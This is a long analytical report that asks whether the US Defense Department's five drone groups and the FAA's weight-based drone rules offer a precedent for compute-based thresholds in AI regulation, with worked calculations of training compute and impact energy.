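# Drone weight and speed classes as a precedent for AI oversight thresholds

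## The argument from drone rules to AI thresholds

The US Department of Defense sorts its drones into five groups by takeoff weight, operating altitude and speed, from Group 1 for the smallest to Group 5 for the largest. For years, some of the department's requirements for drone operators became stricter as the group number rose.

AI regulators face a similar sorting problem. Most AI systems pose little risk of large-scale harm, a few may pose a good deal, and an agency with limited staff must decide which ones to examine. The European Union and California both chose to sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. The drone groups look like a precedent for this because a large agency took a varied and fast-changing technology, measured a few simple things about each machine, and attached rules to the results. Whether the precedent supports anything about AI depends on some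 terms that people in this debate often treat as interchangeable.

### Thresholds and proxies

A threshold is a value of a measured quantity above which a rule applies. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) divide the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks the rule should counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what the rule should require of models above that value. The number reported in newspapers is the answer to only the fourth question. A critic who calls it arbitrary may actually object to the metric or the requirements, and the right reply depends on the objection.

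The metric is nearly always a proxy, measured in place of the harm or risk the rule is meant to address. Nobody can measure harm that has not happened yet, and estimating its likelihood is slow, costly and open to dispute. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires very large online platforms to assess the risks they create for society, but it defines "very large" by number of users, with a threshold of at least 45 million a month on average in the EU.

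*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. But it acknowledges that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for companies. It says these advantages help explain why regulators more commonly use computing power, revenue or spending. Proxies also lead to burdensome inspections of some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

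Hurricane categories show how a proxy can fail even when it is measured accurately. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates storms from 1 to 5 by maximum sustained wind speed alone. It leaves out storm surge, flooding from rain, and tornadoes. Hurricane Ike was a Category 2 storm when it struck Texas in 2008, with a surge of 15 to 20 feet. Hurricane Charley was a Category 4 storm when it struck Florida in 2004, but its surge peaked at 6 to 7 feet. Their categories therefore rank them in the wrong order by surge, and measuring the wind more accurately would not change that.

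Heim and Koessler see a trade-off between how easy something is to measure and how closely it tracks the risk. They would therefore let a crude proxy trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, and reserve burdensome or final duties for a measure that tracks the risk more closely.

### Classification, trigger and limit

One use of dividing lines on a chart is classification, which gives people a shared vocabulary but by itself requires nothing of them. The official purposes of the drone groups are mostly of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists a common understanding of drones within the Defense Department, the integration of military drones into the national airspace, and communication with Congress about the department's needs.

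A trigger is a threshold that starts scrutiny. Crossing it means someone must report, test or explain, and what happens next depends on the findings. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, as Heim and Koessler describe them, officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and do a more thorough study only if it does. The EU's AI threshold is also a trigger. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce the risks. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for deployed AI models, calls this pattern broadly established in the regulatory practice of advanced economies.

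A limit is a line that nobody may cross, such as the legal blood-alcohol level for drivers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, mentions proposals to bar everyone from developing or deploying AI models above a high limit, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational consortium working on safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a plan for graded access to powerful models, reports an earlier framework's argument that a capability threshold alone will not stop an AI system from running out of control, so developers also need a safe operating limit.

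The same classification can serve as a label, a trigger or a limit. "Group 3" is only a label in a briefing. It would become a trigger if an order required a safety review before every Group 3 flight, and a limit if a base commander banned Group 3 aircraft from an airfield. Evidence that a chart works well as vocabulary therefore does not show that it works as a trigger, let alone as a limit.

Tiers are ordered classes that each carry their own requirements. One American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have used tiers for AI. Developers of models that used less computation would have had to register in advance and run benchmarks, while developers of models that used more would have had to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or release.

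### Training compute, with a worked example

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the usual candidate for the role that weight plays in drone rules. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Journalists have confused the two. In 2024, ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gave the US reporting threshold at the time as 10^26 operations "per second", which is a measure of computer speed.

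During training, a language model processes a very large body of text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that supply general-purpose models, gives an approximation for a common type of language model:

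C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. D includes repeats, so one of the Commission's sample models, which went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a D of about 10 trillion. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token, provided they are large relative to the length of text they handle at once.

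Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training run of 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the EU's threshold as 10^25 FLOP and California's as 10^26. The example model is therefore just above the EU threshold and at about an eighth of California's.

One can also calculate the same total from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its full rated speed. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in one of its examples, training the model above would take 10,000 of these chips about 13 weeks.

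The Commission lets developers choose their estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that margin runs from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold falls within this range, so a company could report the model in good faith and still not know which side of the threshold it is on. California's threshold is well outside the range, so the margin makes no difference there.

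There is also some disagreement over what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, known as pre-training. The EU's law also counts later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data.

Training compute is distinct from inference compute and capability. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when somebody runs it. Producing a single answer takes far less computation than training the model, though some techniques improve answers by using more inference compute. Capability means the tasks a model can complete and the problems it can solve in practice, as opposed to its score on the measures of error that developers track during training.

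### The premises

No published author appears to argue directly from the military drone groups to AI, so the argument has no standard wording. Set out plainly, it runs:

1. The drone groups rest on quantities that are easy to measure.
2. Requirements rise with the group.
3. This works because the quantities track the hazard.
4. AI has a quantity with the same virtues.
5. So regulators can tier AI oversight in the same way.

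Published military doctrine and a set of scales would mostly settle premise 1, which holds if two people would put the same aircraft in the same group. They should easily agree on its weight. Altitude and speed depend partly on how the operator flies the drone, so it matters whether the chart refers to maximum or normal values.

Premise 2 is a claim about legal texts. Checking it requires reading the rules on crew training, airworthiness and access to airspace to see which of them mention the groups, what they require of each group, and when they were in force. The purposes in the *Defense Primer* cannot establish whether the premise is true, because a department can use common terms without attaching any duties to them.

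The argument depends most on premise 3, which also needs the most varied evidence. Calculations and crash tests can show whether heavier and faster drones injure people more severely on impact. Researchers also need to look for exceptions, such as drones that do harm without hitting anyone. The word "because" needs separate evidence, since the groups might have worked for an unrelated reason, such as one department giving orders to everyone who flies the aircraft. In that case, we would learn little from their success about the choice of weight. Comparing accident rates before and after a rule change would help to separate these explanations.

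The literature on AI regulation already offers a rough checklist for premise 4. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the legal research institute LawAI (2025) asked for a threshold that is clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk or benefit at issue. It considered compute imperfect but closer to this description than criteria based on the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the EU's compute threshold, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that developers can measure and report training compute reliably. If they can, independent audits of their records should confirm the figures. The second is that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones. If it does, tests of dangerous abilities should give different results for models above and below it, and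 so eventually should records of actual harm. The third is that the threshold will stay useful as the field advances, which only repeated measurement over several years can show.

Heim and Koessler give another reason to test the connection between compute and risk in stages. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and confirming one does not confirm the others. The same tests apply to other measures that could serve the role weight serves in drone rules, such as measured capability or the size of the developer.

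The step to 5 is an argument by analogy, and "in the same way" is ambiguous. It could mean that tiers provide a common vocabulary for AI systems, that they trigger closer scrutiny, or that they alone determine what a developer must do. Heim and Koessler defend compute as an "initial filter" but generally oppose using it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must finally adopt, so a reader could accept premise 4 and still reject the third reading. Evidence on this step could come from sorting real AI systems, including awkward cases, into tiers and comparing the results with what closer examination finds. It could also come from observing how developers respond to a threshold, since a company that knows the number can design a model to stay below it, and how quickly officials adjust the threshold when the technology changes.

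## The Pentagon's five drone groups and the rules attached to them

*Joint Publication 3-30*, the US military's doctrine for joint air operations, contains the chart of drone groups. The current edition dates from 28 April 2025. The weights are maximum takeoff weights, the most a drone may weigh at takeoff with its fuel and payload, and the altitudes are those at which it normally operates.

| Group | Maximum takeoff weight | Normal operating altitude | Speed | Example |
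|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20 lb | Below 1,200 ft above the ground | Below 100 knots | RQ-11 Raven |
| 2 | 21–55 lb | Below 3,500 ft above the ground | Below 250 knots | ScanEagle |
| 3 | Over 55 lb, under 1,320 lb | Below 18,000 ft above sea level | Below 250 knots | RQ-7 Shadow |
| 4 | Over 1,320 lb | Below 18,000 ft above sea level | Any | MQ-1 Predator |
| 5 | Over 1,320 lb | Above 18,000 ft above sea level | Any | RQ-4 Global Hawk |

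The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* gives these figures, and they appear to be unchanged in the 2025 edition of the joint publication. The U.S. Marine Corps' November 2025 order, *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy*, takes its definitions of Groups 1 and 2 from the joint publication and gives the same weights, altitudes and speeds. The Department of Defense's July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, puts Group 3 at 56 to 1,319 pounds. For Groups 4 and 5, *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, uses the same thresholds of 1,320 pounds and 18,000 feet, though it refers readers to the 2019 edition.

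The groups are very wide. Group 3 covers a 24-fold range of weight, and some critics cited by the Congressional Research Service consider it too broad. The top group has no maximum weight. The FAA notes that the Global Hawk, which is in that group, regularly flies at about 32,000 pounds, or about 24 times the group's lower limit.

Most of the Pentagon's drones were small. AINonline's *Pentagon Issues 25 Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014) reports an inventory of 10,964 military drones in July 2013, of which 7,332 were Ravens, a hand-launched Group 1 model. The Air Force had 112 MQ-9 Reapers and 35 Global Hawks. With so few large aircraft in the fleet, an agency could easily have concentrated its attention on them.

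### From missions to weights

In 1988, on orders from Congress, a joint program office published the Defense Department's first master plan for drones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department at first classified drones by mission, with classes such as close-range, medium-range and strategic, but its later plans gave more emphasis to physical and operating characteristics such as weight and airspeed.

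By the 2000s the Pentagon was using three categories of drone, built around civil aviation rules. In its 2009 roadmap, it explained that it needed such categories to settle where drones could fly, what airworthiness standards they had to meet, how their operators should train, and who had right of way. It planned to treat the smallest drones, such as the Raven, like radio-controlled model aircraft, for which the FAA had only advisory guidance. It would treat mid-sized drones such as the Shadow like ultralights and light-sport aircraft, and the Predator and Global Hawk much like aircraft with a pilot on board.

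Outside restricted military airspace in the United States, drones share the sky with airliners and private planes, and the Department of Defense's drones needed case-by-case authorization to fly there. The department wanted to replace these authorizations, but it had to overcome its drones' poor safety record. It acknowledged that drones had historically had accidents at ten to a hundred times the rate of the military's piloted aircraft, though the gap was closing.

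In 2007 the Joint UAS Center of Excellence, a military body that coordinated drone policy among the services, proposed replacing the three classes with five groups. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved an amended version on 25 November 2008.

Several of the new dividing lines match older ones in aviation rules. The 55-pound line is the FAA's limit for a small drone, and the Congressional Research Service says the department chose its attributes and dividing lines partly to align with the FAA. The 18,000-foot line is the floor of Class A airspace, where every flight must follow instrument flight rules under air traffic control. The 100-knot and 250-knot lines are the speed limits the department had proposed for the two lower categories of its earlier scheme.

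The chart has a respectable origin in air traffic management, but the Congressional Research Service's history of the groups mentions no tests of how badly a drone of a given weight injures people. Any evidence that weight tracks that hazard has to come from another source.

The services also wanted a common language. In its 2010 drone roadmap, *Eyes of the Army*, the U.S. Army called weight, altitude and speed "enduring" attributes. It noted that they let people classify a drone regardless of its payload or who commands it, so the Defense Department left out payload knowingly.

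NATO presented a guide in 2009 that has three classes and subdivides the heaviest by mission. Critics of the American chart complain that it doesn't match the allies' scheme and doesn't measure automation, while others praise its flexibility. Congress ordered a review of the American classification in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022.

### Would two people choose the same group?

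The chart's weight limits are nearly always unambiguous, as premise 1 requires, but they are careless at the edges. A drone of exactly 1,320 pounds belongs to no group, because Group 3 ends below that weight and Groups 4 and 5 begin above it. A drone of exactly 55 pounds is in Group 2, but it is large under the FAA's manual.

Altitude and speed are less straightforward. In the notes to its 2009 chart, the Department of Defense describes a Group 2 drone as one that "typically" weighs 21 to 55 pounds and "normally" operates below 3,500 feet. One flight at 4,000 feet would presumably not move it into Group 3, but fifty might, and the notes give no cutoff. This vagueness does no harm in a briefing, where everyone understands what a typical Group 2 drone is. But when a training requirement depends on the drone's group, somebody has to decide what is normal for each aircraft.

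The department mostly avoids the difficulty by classifying aircraft models rather than individual flights. Its 2009 chart lists representative aircraft beside each group, so a commander with a Raven can look up its group. New or unusual aircraft are harder to classify. The same document gives two speed limits for Group 1, 100 knots in the table and 250 knots in the notes below it. A 15-pound drone that flies at 150 knots is in Group 1 under the notes but too fast under the table. The Marine Corps now uses 100 knots.

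The U.S. Army gave a general rule in 2010 for drones whose characteristics fall in different groups: the highest of those groups applies. A drone with two characteristics in Group 1 and one in Group 2 is therefore a Group 2 drone. The Pentagon's 2009 chart contains this rule only for lighter-than-air craft, such as balloons and airships.

The difference matters for light aircraft that fly high. A drone that weighs 1,000 pounds and normally cruises at 20,000 feet has a Group 3 weight and a Group 5 altitude. The Army's rule puts it in Group 5, alongside the 32,000-pound Global Hawk. Under the department's notes, it fits neither group's description, so an official would have to choose. The Army's rule is more cautious and always assigns a group.

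The same trouble arises with a real aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper. The Department of Defense listed the MQ-9A in Group 5 in 2009, and AINonline reports the same classification in the 2013 roadmap. The FAA's manual for pilots, however, gives the MQ-9 as an example of a Group 4 aircraft. The Reaper weighs more than 1,320 pounds, but Groups 4 and 5 have the same weight and speed limits. They differ only in whether the aircraft normally flies above 18,000 feet. That depends on the aircraft's missions as well as its design, so different operators could classify it differently. One of the lists may also be wrong.

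Premise 1 therefore holds well for weight but less well for the chart as a whole. It is weakest between Groups 4 and 5, because weight and speed do not distinguish them.

### What the group decided

The clearest evidence for premise 2, that requirements rise with the group, was a crew training instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. CJCSI 3255.01, *Joint Unmanned Aircraft Systems Minimum Training Standards*, set four levels of basic qualification for drone operators. It required level I for Group 1, level II for Groups 2 and 3, level III for Group 4 and level IV for Group 5. The required level did not change at 55 pounds, the line between Groups 2 and 3 and the one that matters most in civil law.

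The levels were defined by airspace, as the definitions still used by the Marine Corps show. A Group 1 drone typically flies by visual flight rules below 1,200 feet, in restricted airspace or in Classes E and G. Air traffic controllers do not control Class G, while Class E is controlled but has relatively light requirements. A Group 2 drone may also fly in Class D, the airspace around smaller airports with a control tower. Classes B and C surround busier airports, and Class A starts at 18,000 feet.

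Operators need to know more in busier airspace, whatever the drone weighs. The 2009 roadmap lists many subjects for operators of the largest drones, including airspace clearances, communication with air traffic control, flight planning, weather, and what to do when the control link fails. The department had also agreed with the FAA to meet or exceed civil training standards, and in return the FAA accepted military-rated pilots into national airspace.

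This limits what we can infer from the rising requirements. The group was a proxy for the airspace a drone would probably use, and the airspace was a proxy for the risk of hitting another aircraft. Heavier drones needed better-qualified crews largely because they flew higher and among more traffic. The training rule would have made sense even if a falling 1,000-pound drone were no more dangerous to people on the ground than a 10-pound one.

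When a drone's group didn't match the airspace it flew in, the services could base training requirements on the airspace directly. The U.S. Navy's *COMNAVAIRFORINST 3710.9* required operators of Group 1 and 2 drones to complete both level I and level II before flying in Class D, E or G airspace. They needed further qualifications to enter Class A, B or C, or to fly by instruments. The training required for the same drone could therefore vary with where and how it was flown. The Navy was also stricter than the joint minimum, which required only level I for Group 1.

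The rules were not very burdensome for the lowest groups. The Naval Postgraduate School's *sUAS Training* lists a single four-hour course that covers levels I and II together.

Airworthiness rules, which concern whether an aircraft is safe to fly, were also stricter for the higher groups. The U.S. Army stated in 2010 that drones in Groups 4 and 5 had to meet Defense Department airworthiness standards before flying in national airspace. Its description of Group 3 included no such requirement. But even operators of the smallest drones had to provide evidence of airworthiness under the three-category scheme in the 2009 roadmap.

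### The exemptions of 2025

On 10 July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed many of the rules for the two smallest groups. In a memorandum, he told the military departments to set airworthiness requirements for drones but exempt Groups 1 and 2, "with few exceptions". He also directed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to revise the training instruction immediately so that it no longer covered those groups. Each service would decide how to train operators of these drones.

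The memorandum also let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones on their own authority, including prototypes and aircraft that troops had built. For accounting purposes, units would treat Group 1 and 2 drones as consumable supplies, not durable property, because in Hegseth's words they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". Breaking Defense reported that the guidance was meant to remove accounting obstacles to buying drones quickly and training with them realistically.

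Hegseth's reasons were military and industrial. He wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that adversaries were producing millions of cheap ones, and that American units lacked the small drones they needed. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote. He included no accident figures in the memorandum and did not argue that drones under 55 pounds had proved safer than expected.

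Hegseth had asked for the joint training instruction to be revised to exclude Groups 1 and 2. Seven weeks later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cancellation of CJCS Instruction 3255.01* (2025), dated 28 August, withdrew the whole document. The only explanation given was that the instruction "has served the purpose for which it was issued". The cancellation also removed the joint minimum for Groups 3, 4 and 5, which had drawn no criticism in the July memorandum.

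These events partly support the argument and partly weaken it. The airworthiness exemption draws a clearer line than earlier uses of the groups did, since drones in Groups 1 and 2 are now generally exempt and those in Group 3 and above are not. But tiers also make deregulation easy. Once every rule refers to "Group 1 and Group 2", an official can lift a requirement from most of the fleet in one sentence, without examining any particular aircraft. The cancellation also removed the best example of a requirement that rose step by step through all five groups, so the drone groups can be cited as a working system of graduated training rules only for the period before August 2025.

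### What still depends on the group

The services have kept their own rules. In November 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps aligned its policy with the July memorandum and kept stricter operator requirements for drones above 20 pounds. Any Marine may operate a Group 1 drone after completing the required training, which includes a course on the particular model and the basic level I qualification. A Group 2 drone generally requires an operator whose military occupation is flying small drones, with exceptions for special operations troops. The qualification levels remain in use, although the instruction that established them is no longer in effect.

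A drone's group also determines which office is in charge of it. The Marine Corps' operations staff governs Groups 1 and 2, and its aviation staff governs Groups 3 to 5. The order did not change the operating requirements for Group 3 and above. For Groups 1 and 2, it kept some duties that apply regardless of weight. Marines must still report a mishap that injures someone, damages property or causes the unintentional loss of a drone, even if the drone was a consumable that the unit made itself.

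The Air Force has a separate manual for Groups 1 and 2. In August 2025, a month after Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of the Air Force (2025) updated its evaluation forms and replaced the manual's drone chart with the one from the April edition of the joint publication. It still required operators of these drones to be evaluated every two years. Hegseth had delegated the training of small-drone crews to the services, and at least these two continued to require a good deal of training.

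Buyers also use the groups. DVIDS's *Army Advances Group 4+ S/VTOL Challenge* (2026) describes an effort, announced in March, to find large drones that can take off vertically or from a short runway. The Army uses "Group 4+" to tell manufacturers roughly what size of aircraft it wants. Used this way, the term imposes no safety requirement.

The Marine Corps order also contains two exceptions to the group chart. The first is a waiver for the TRV-150, a Group 3 drone that carries supplies to troops. The head of Marine aviation has allowed units to operate and maintain it as if it were in Group 2, so Marines whose main job is something else can fly it after local training. The second exception covers small drones that an official body designates as weapon systems. The order no longer treats these as ordinary small drones, and the training staff governs their use on ranges. The Marine Corps evidently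 found that weight, altitude and speed were the wrong basis, or an insufficient one, for deciding which rules should apply to the cargo drone and to armed drones. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons likewise does not depend on the groups.

### Two meanings of "small"

Everyday words for the groups, such as "small", have caused more confusion than the group numbers. Most Defense Department policy defines a "small" drone as one under 55 pounds, as federal law does. Hegseth's memorandum uses the word for Groups 1 and 2. Two Army analysts, Braszko and Marvel, use it the same way in a handbook on managing airspace for small drones, but they warn that the term "is not yet doctrinal".

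Policy on defending against drones counts Group 3 as "small." The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive that made the Army responsible for this work covers aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds. A 600-pound drone is therefore small if an enemy sends it toward an American base, but not if an American unit flies it. The Air Force uses both meanings. Its manual on managing small drones covers Groups 1 to 3, while its manual on operating them covers only Groups 1 and 2.

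The difference probably makes sense because the rules have different purposes. Air defenders may need the same equipment to stop a 600-pound drone as a 50-pound one, but rules for operators have to deal with crew skills and shared airspace, where the two aircraft have less in common. The numbered groups let each rule draw its line in a different place without ambiguity, provided that people write "Groups 1 to 3" and leave out the adjective. The same ambiguity could easily arise with "frontier" AI models, a label that different documents already define differently.

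### Who has to follow the groups

The groups do not bind civilian drones. The FAA uses them in its manual to give pilots an idea of the military aircraft they might encounter, and it states that the classifications "do not apply to non-DoD civil aircraft". Most civilian operators with drones under 55 pounds fly under a set of FAA regulations known as Part 107. Operators of heavier drones generally ask for an exemption, and the FAA considers the risk of the particular operation. The Defense Department's lawyers concluded in 2019 that Part 107 does not apply to the department's drones, as the Department of the Air Force notes in its manual.

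Military operators also remain responsible for judging whether their aircraft are airworthy and their crews are qualified. The department that writes the group rules employs nearly everyone who has to obey them, apart from some contractors. This helps explain how the chart can work with "typically" and "normally" in its definitions. A senior officer decides doubtful cases, as happened with the TRV-150, and the unit has no commercial interest in contesting the decision. An AI regulator would be writing rules for private companies, some of which would gain a great deal from falling below a threshold, so its definitions would need to withstand legal challenges.

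## How weight and speed relate to injury

Premise 3 is that the drone groups work because weight, altitude and speed correlate with the hazard. The main evidence comes from civil aviation, where regulators have had to decide how heavy a drone can be before it endangers the people beneath it. The premise is most likely to hold for drones falling on people, because the damage depends on well-understood physics.

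### Impact energy

A moving drone carries kinetic energy, and in a collision some of it goes into bending and breaking whatever the drone hits. To find the amount, suppose a constant force F accelerates a drone of mass m from rest to speed v over a distance d. The force does work equal to F × d. By Newton's second law, F = m × a, where a is the acceleration. For constant acceleration from rest, v² = 2 × a × d, so a × d = ½ × v². Therefore:

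E = F × d = m × a × d = ½ × m × v²

Kinetic energy is in joules (J) when mass is in kilograms and speed is in meters per second. American regulators often use foot-pounds, each about 1.36 J. A 1 kg drone at 10 m/s carries 50 J. Doubling its weight to 2 kg doubles the energy to 100 J, while doubling its speed to 20 m/s quadruples the energy to 200 J.

This makes speed look like the better quantity to regulate. In a long fall, however, weight helps to determine speed. A falling drone stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight. Air resistance is ½ × ρ × C × A × v², where ρ is the density of the air, C is the drag coefficient (lower for streamlined shapes) and A is the area that faces the airflow. Setting this equal to m × g, the drone's weight, and solving for the energy gives:

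E = m² × g / (ρ × C × A)

If one of two drones of the same size and shape is twice as heavy, it lands with four times the energy. Heavier drones are usually larger, though, and the extra size slows their fall, so doubling the weight while keeping the same shape and density multiplies the energy by about 2.5. Weight is therefore a better guide to a falling drone's landing energy than the first formula implies.

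### The 250-gram registration line

In 2015 the FAA decided to make hobbyists register their drones so it could trace owners and teach them the rules. The FAA (2015) had received 1,133 reports of drone activity in the first eleven months of the year, compared with 238 in all of 2014. In one crash in Pasadena, debris cut and bruised an 11-month-old girl in a stroller.

The FAA asked a task force of 25 companies and associations which drones to exempt from registration. The group considered speed, impact energy, payload and equipment, but chose weight because owners could easily understand and apply it. The FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) explains its calculation of the weight limit.

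The task force began with an energy of 80 J. It took from earlier British and American reports an estimate that an object with this energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it strikes on the head. To convert energy into weight, it assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimeters, with a drag coefficient of 0.3, falling through air at sea level. It arrived at a 250-gram drone falling at 25 m/s, or about 57 miles per hour. The figures agree:

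½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 J

The next step was to estimate deaths per flight hour. The task force multiplied the drone's area (0.02 square meters) by the number of people per square meter (0.0039, or 10,000 per square mile), the share of people outdoors and exposed (0.2), and the chance that a strike kills (0.3). It then divided by the assumed time between failures, 100 hours:

(0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

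The task force accepted a risk of about one death in 21 million flight hours for drones. It put the actual risk in general aviation, which is mostly private flying, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about a thousand times higher. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than general aviation.

The task force set the 250-gram limit by accepting a 30% chance of death per strike, and it gave no separate argument for 30%. The hourly risk did not determine the limit, because weight affects that risk mainly through the chance that a strike kills. Even if every strike were fatal, the hourly risk would rise only to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, still about 300 times lower than in general aviation. The calculation also treats each person as a point on the ground, and allowing for the width of a human body would raise the risk.

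Some members thought a 250-gram threshold would bring toys into the registration system, while others wanted no exemption at all. They agreed on the number for registration only, and asked the FAA not to reuse it for flight restrictions unless safety required it. Registration was to be free and online, and Heim and Koessler would accept a crude proxy for such a light duty.

### DJI's objections

DJI, the world's largest drone company, had a seat on the task force. A year later, two DJI employees, Stockwell and Schulman (2016), argued in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* that the 250-gram threshold should have been nearly ten times higher. DJI had an obvious interest in a higher threshold, since regulators abroad had begun to consider 250 grams for their own rules. DSIAC's *How 1960s Nuclear-Fallout Math Influences Today's Drone Regulations* (2017), a short notice about the paper, calls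 it "technical and thorough (and, to be sure, self-serving)".

Stockwell and Schulman's simplest objection is about drag. They pointed out that a drag coefficient of 0.3 is typical of a sports car, while a cube's is about 1. With a coefficient of 1, a 250-gram drone lands with only 25 J of energy, and a drone can weigh 450 grams before it reaches 80 J. A drone that heavy would probably also be larger, and allowing for that raises the limit to 550 grams. Both results follow from the formula for a falling drone, and the objection seems sound for quadcopters. Stockwell and Schulman then assumed that only a third of the energy passes into the person, which raised the limit to 1.1 kg.

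They also traced the 30% figure back through four reports to a 1968 study of casualties in a hypothetical nuclear war. Its researchers extrapolated from data on objects lighter than 10 grams to objects of up to about 50 kilograms. They assumed that the war had destroyed the health system, so they counted even superficial wounds as 10% fatal.

Stockwell and Schulman compared the old curve with records of police "less-lethal" rounds, such as beanbags fired from shotguns. These carry roughly 160 to 250 J, and the curve predicts that 80% to 95% of hits would kill. A US Justice Department report on 373 incidents lists 782 injuries and 8 deaths. This is strong evidence against applying the curve to blunt impacts in general, but weaker evidence about drones, because the 80 J estimate was for blows to the head and police are usually trained to aim these rounds elsewhere. Stockwell and Schulman still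 took 200 J as their new standard and arrived at 2.2 kg.

Stockwell and Schulman estimated the hourly risk using plausible ranges for every factor. Their results ran from 10⁻¹³ deaths per hour, for a skilled pilot in an empty park, to 10⁻², for a novice over a crowded beach. The chance that a strike kills accounted for only two of those eleven orders of magnitude. Where people fly and how well they fly matter much more. Stockwell and Schulman disputed the weight threshold but did not propose abandoning weight, which they considered far easier to measure than other aspects of a drone's performance.

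### Crash tests

Stockwell and Schulman had assumed how much energy a drone transfers to a person it hits. ASSURE, an FAA-funded university research alliance, tested this with crash dummies. In *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation*, Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues (2016) dropped a DJI Phantom 3 onto a dummy's head. In tests added to the report in 2017, they did the same with a steel plate and a wooden block of equal mass, at nearly the same speed. From the forces on the dummy, they estimated a 99% chance of at least a moderate head injury for steel and wood, and less than 0.1% for the drone. They put the chance of a serious neck injury at about two-thirds for steel and wood, and below 12.5% for the drone.

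DJI said the FAA-funded tests validated its finding that older standards "grossly overstate the risks" (DRONELIFE, 2017). The tests supported DJI on energy transfer, at least, because the plastic drone flexed and absorbed much of the impact.

The tests also showed how much injury can vary when weight and speed stay the same. In three horizontal impacts at 12.3 feet per second with the same model of drone, the dummy's head reached peak accelerations of 25, 61 and 43 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). In the 25 g impact, the drone struck slightly off center and rotated away.

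The first study used only one type of drone and no human bodies. A larger follow-up, *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021), tested 16 drones and various objects weighing 0.75 to 13.2 pounds on dummies and cadavers. DJI and other manufacturers supported the project, some by supplying aircraft. Of 33 high-speed drone impacts on cadavers, only one caused a visible skeletal injury. The researchers warned that concussion might be common in harder collisions, but they had no validated way to estimate it for drones. They concluded that injury depends on both impact energy and the drone's construction.

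### Rules for flight over people

The FAA used these results when it wrote rules for flying small drones over people not involved in the flight. Its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) creates four categories, all for drones under 55 pounds.

| Category | Which drones qualify | Main limits on flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less | No sustained flight over open-air crowds without remote identification |
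| 2 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) | Same as Category 1 |
| 3 | Injury less severe than a rigid object causes by transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 J) | Never over open-air crowds; elsewhere, only over closed sites where people have had notice, or without lingering over anyone |
| 4 | Drones with an airworthiness certificate | Same as Category 1, plus any limits in the approved flight manual |

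Drones in the first three categories also must not have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. The FAA added this condition to Category 1 after airline pilots' groups objected that even a light drone's propellers can cut people.

Categories 2 and 3 limit the injury a drone could cause rather than its total energy. A manufacturer must show that its drone would injure a person less than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds for Category 2, or 25 for Category 3. Using ASSURE's dummy tests, the FAA calculated that a Phantom 3 striking in a certain orientation could carry 130 foot-pounds before it caused as much head injury as a rigid object transferring 11, and 220 before it caused as much as one transferring 25. A limit of 11 foot-pounds on total energy would ban the Phantom 3 at speeds where it meets the injury standard, and manufacturers would gain nothing by making their drones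 softer.

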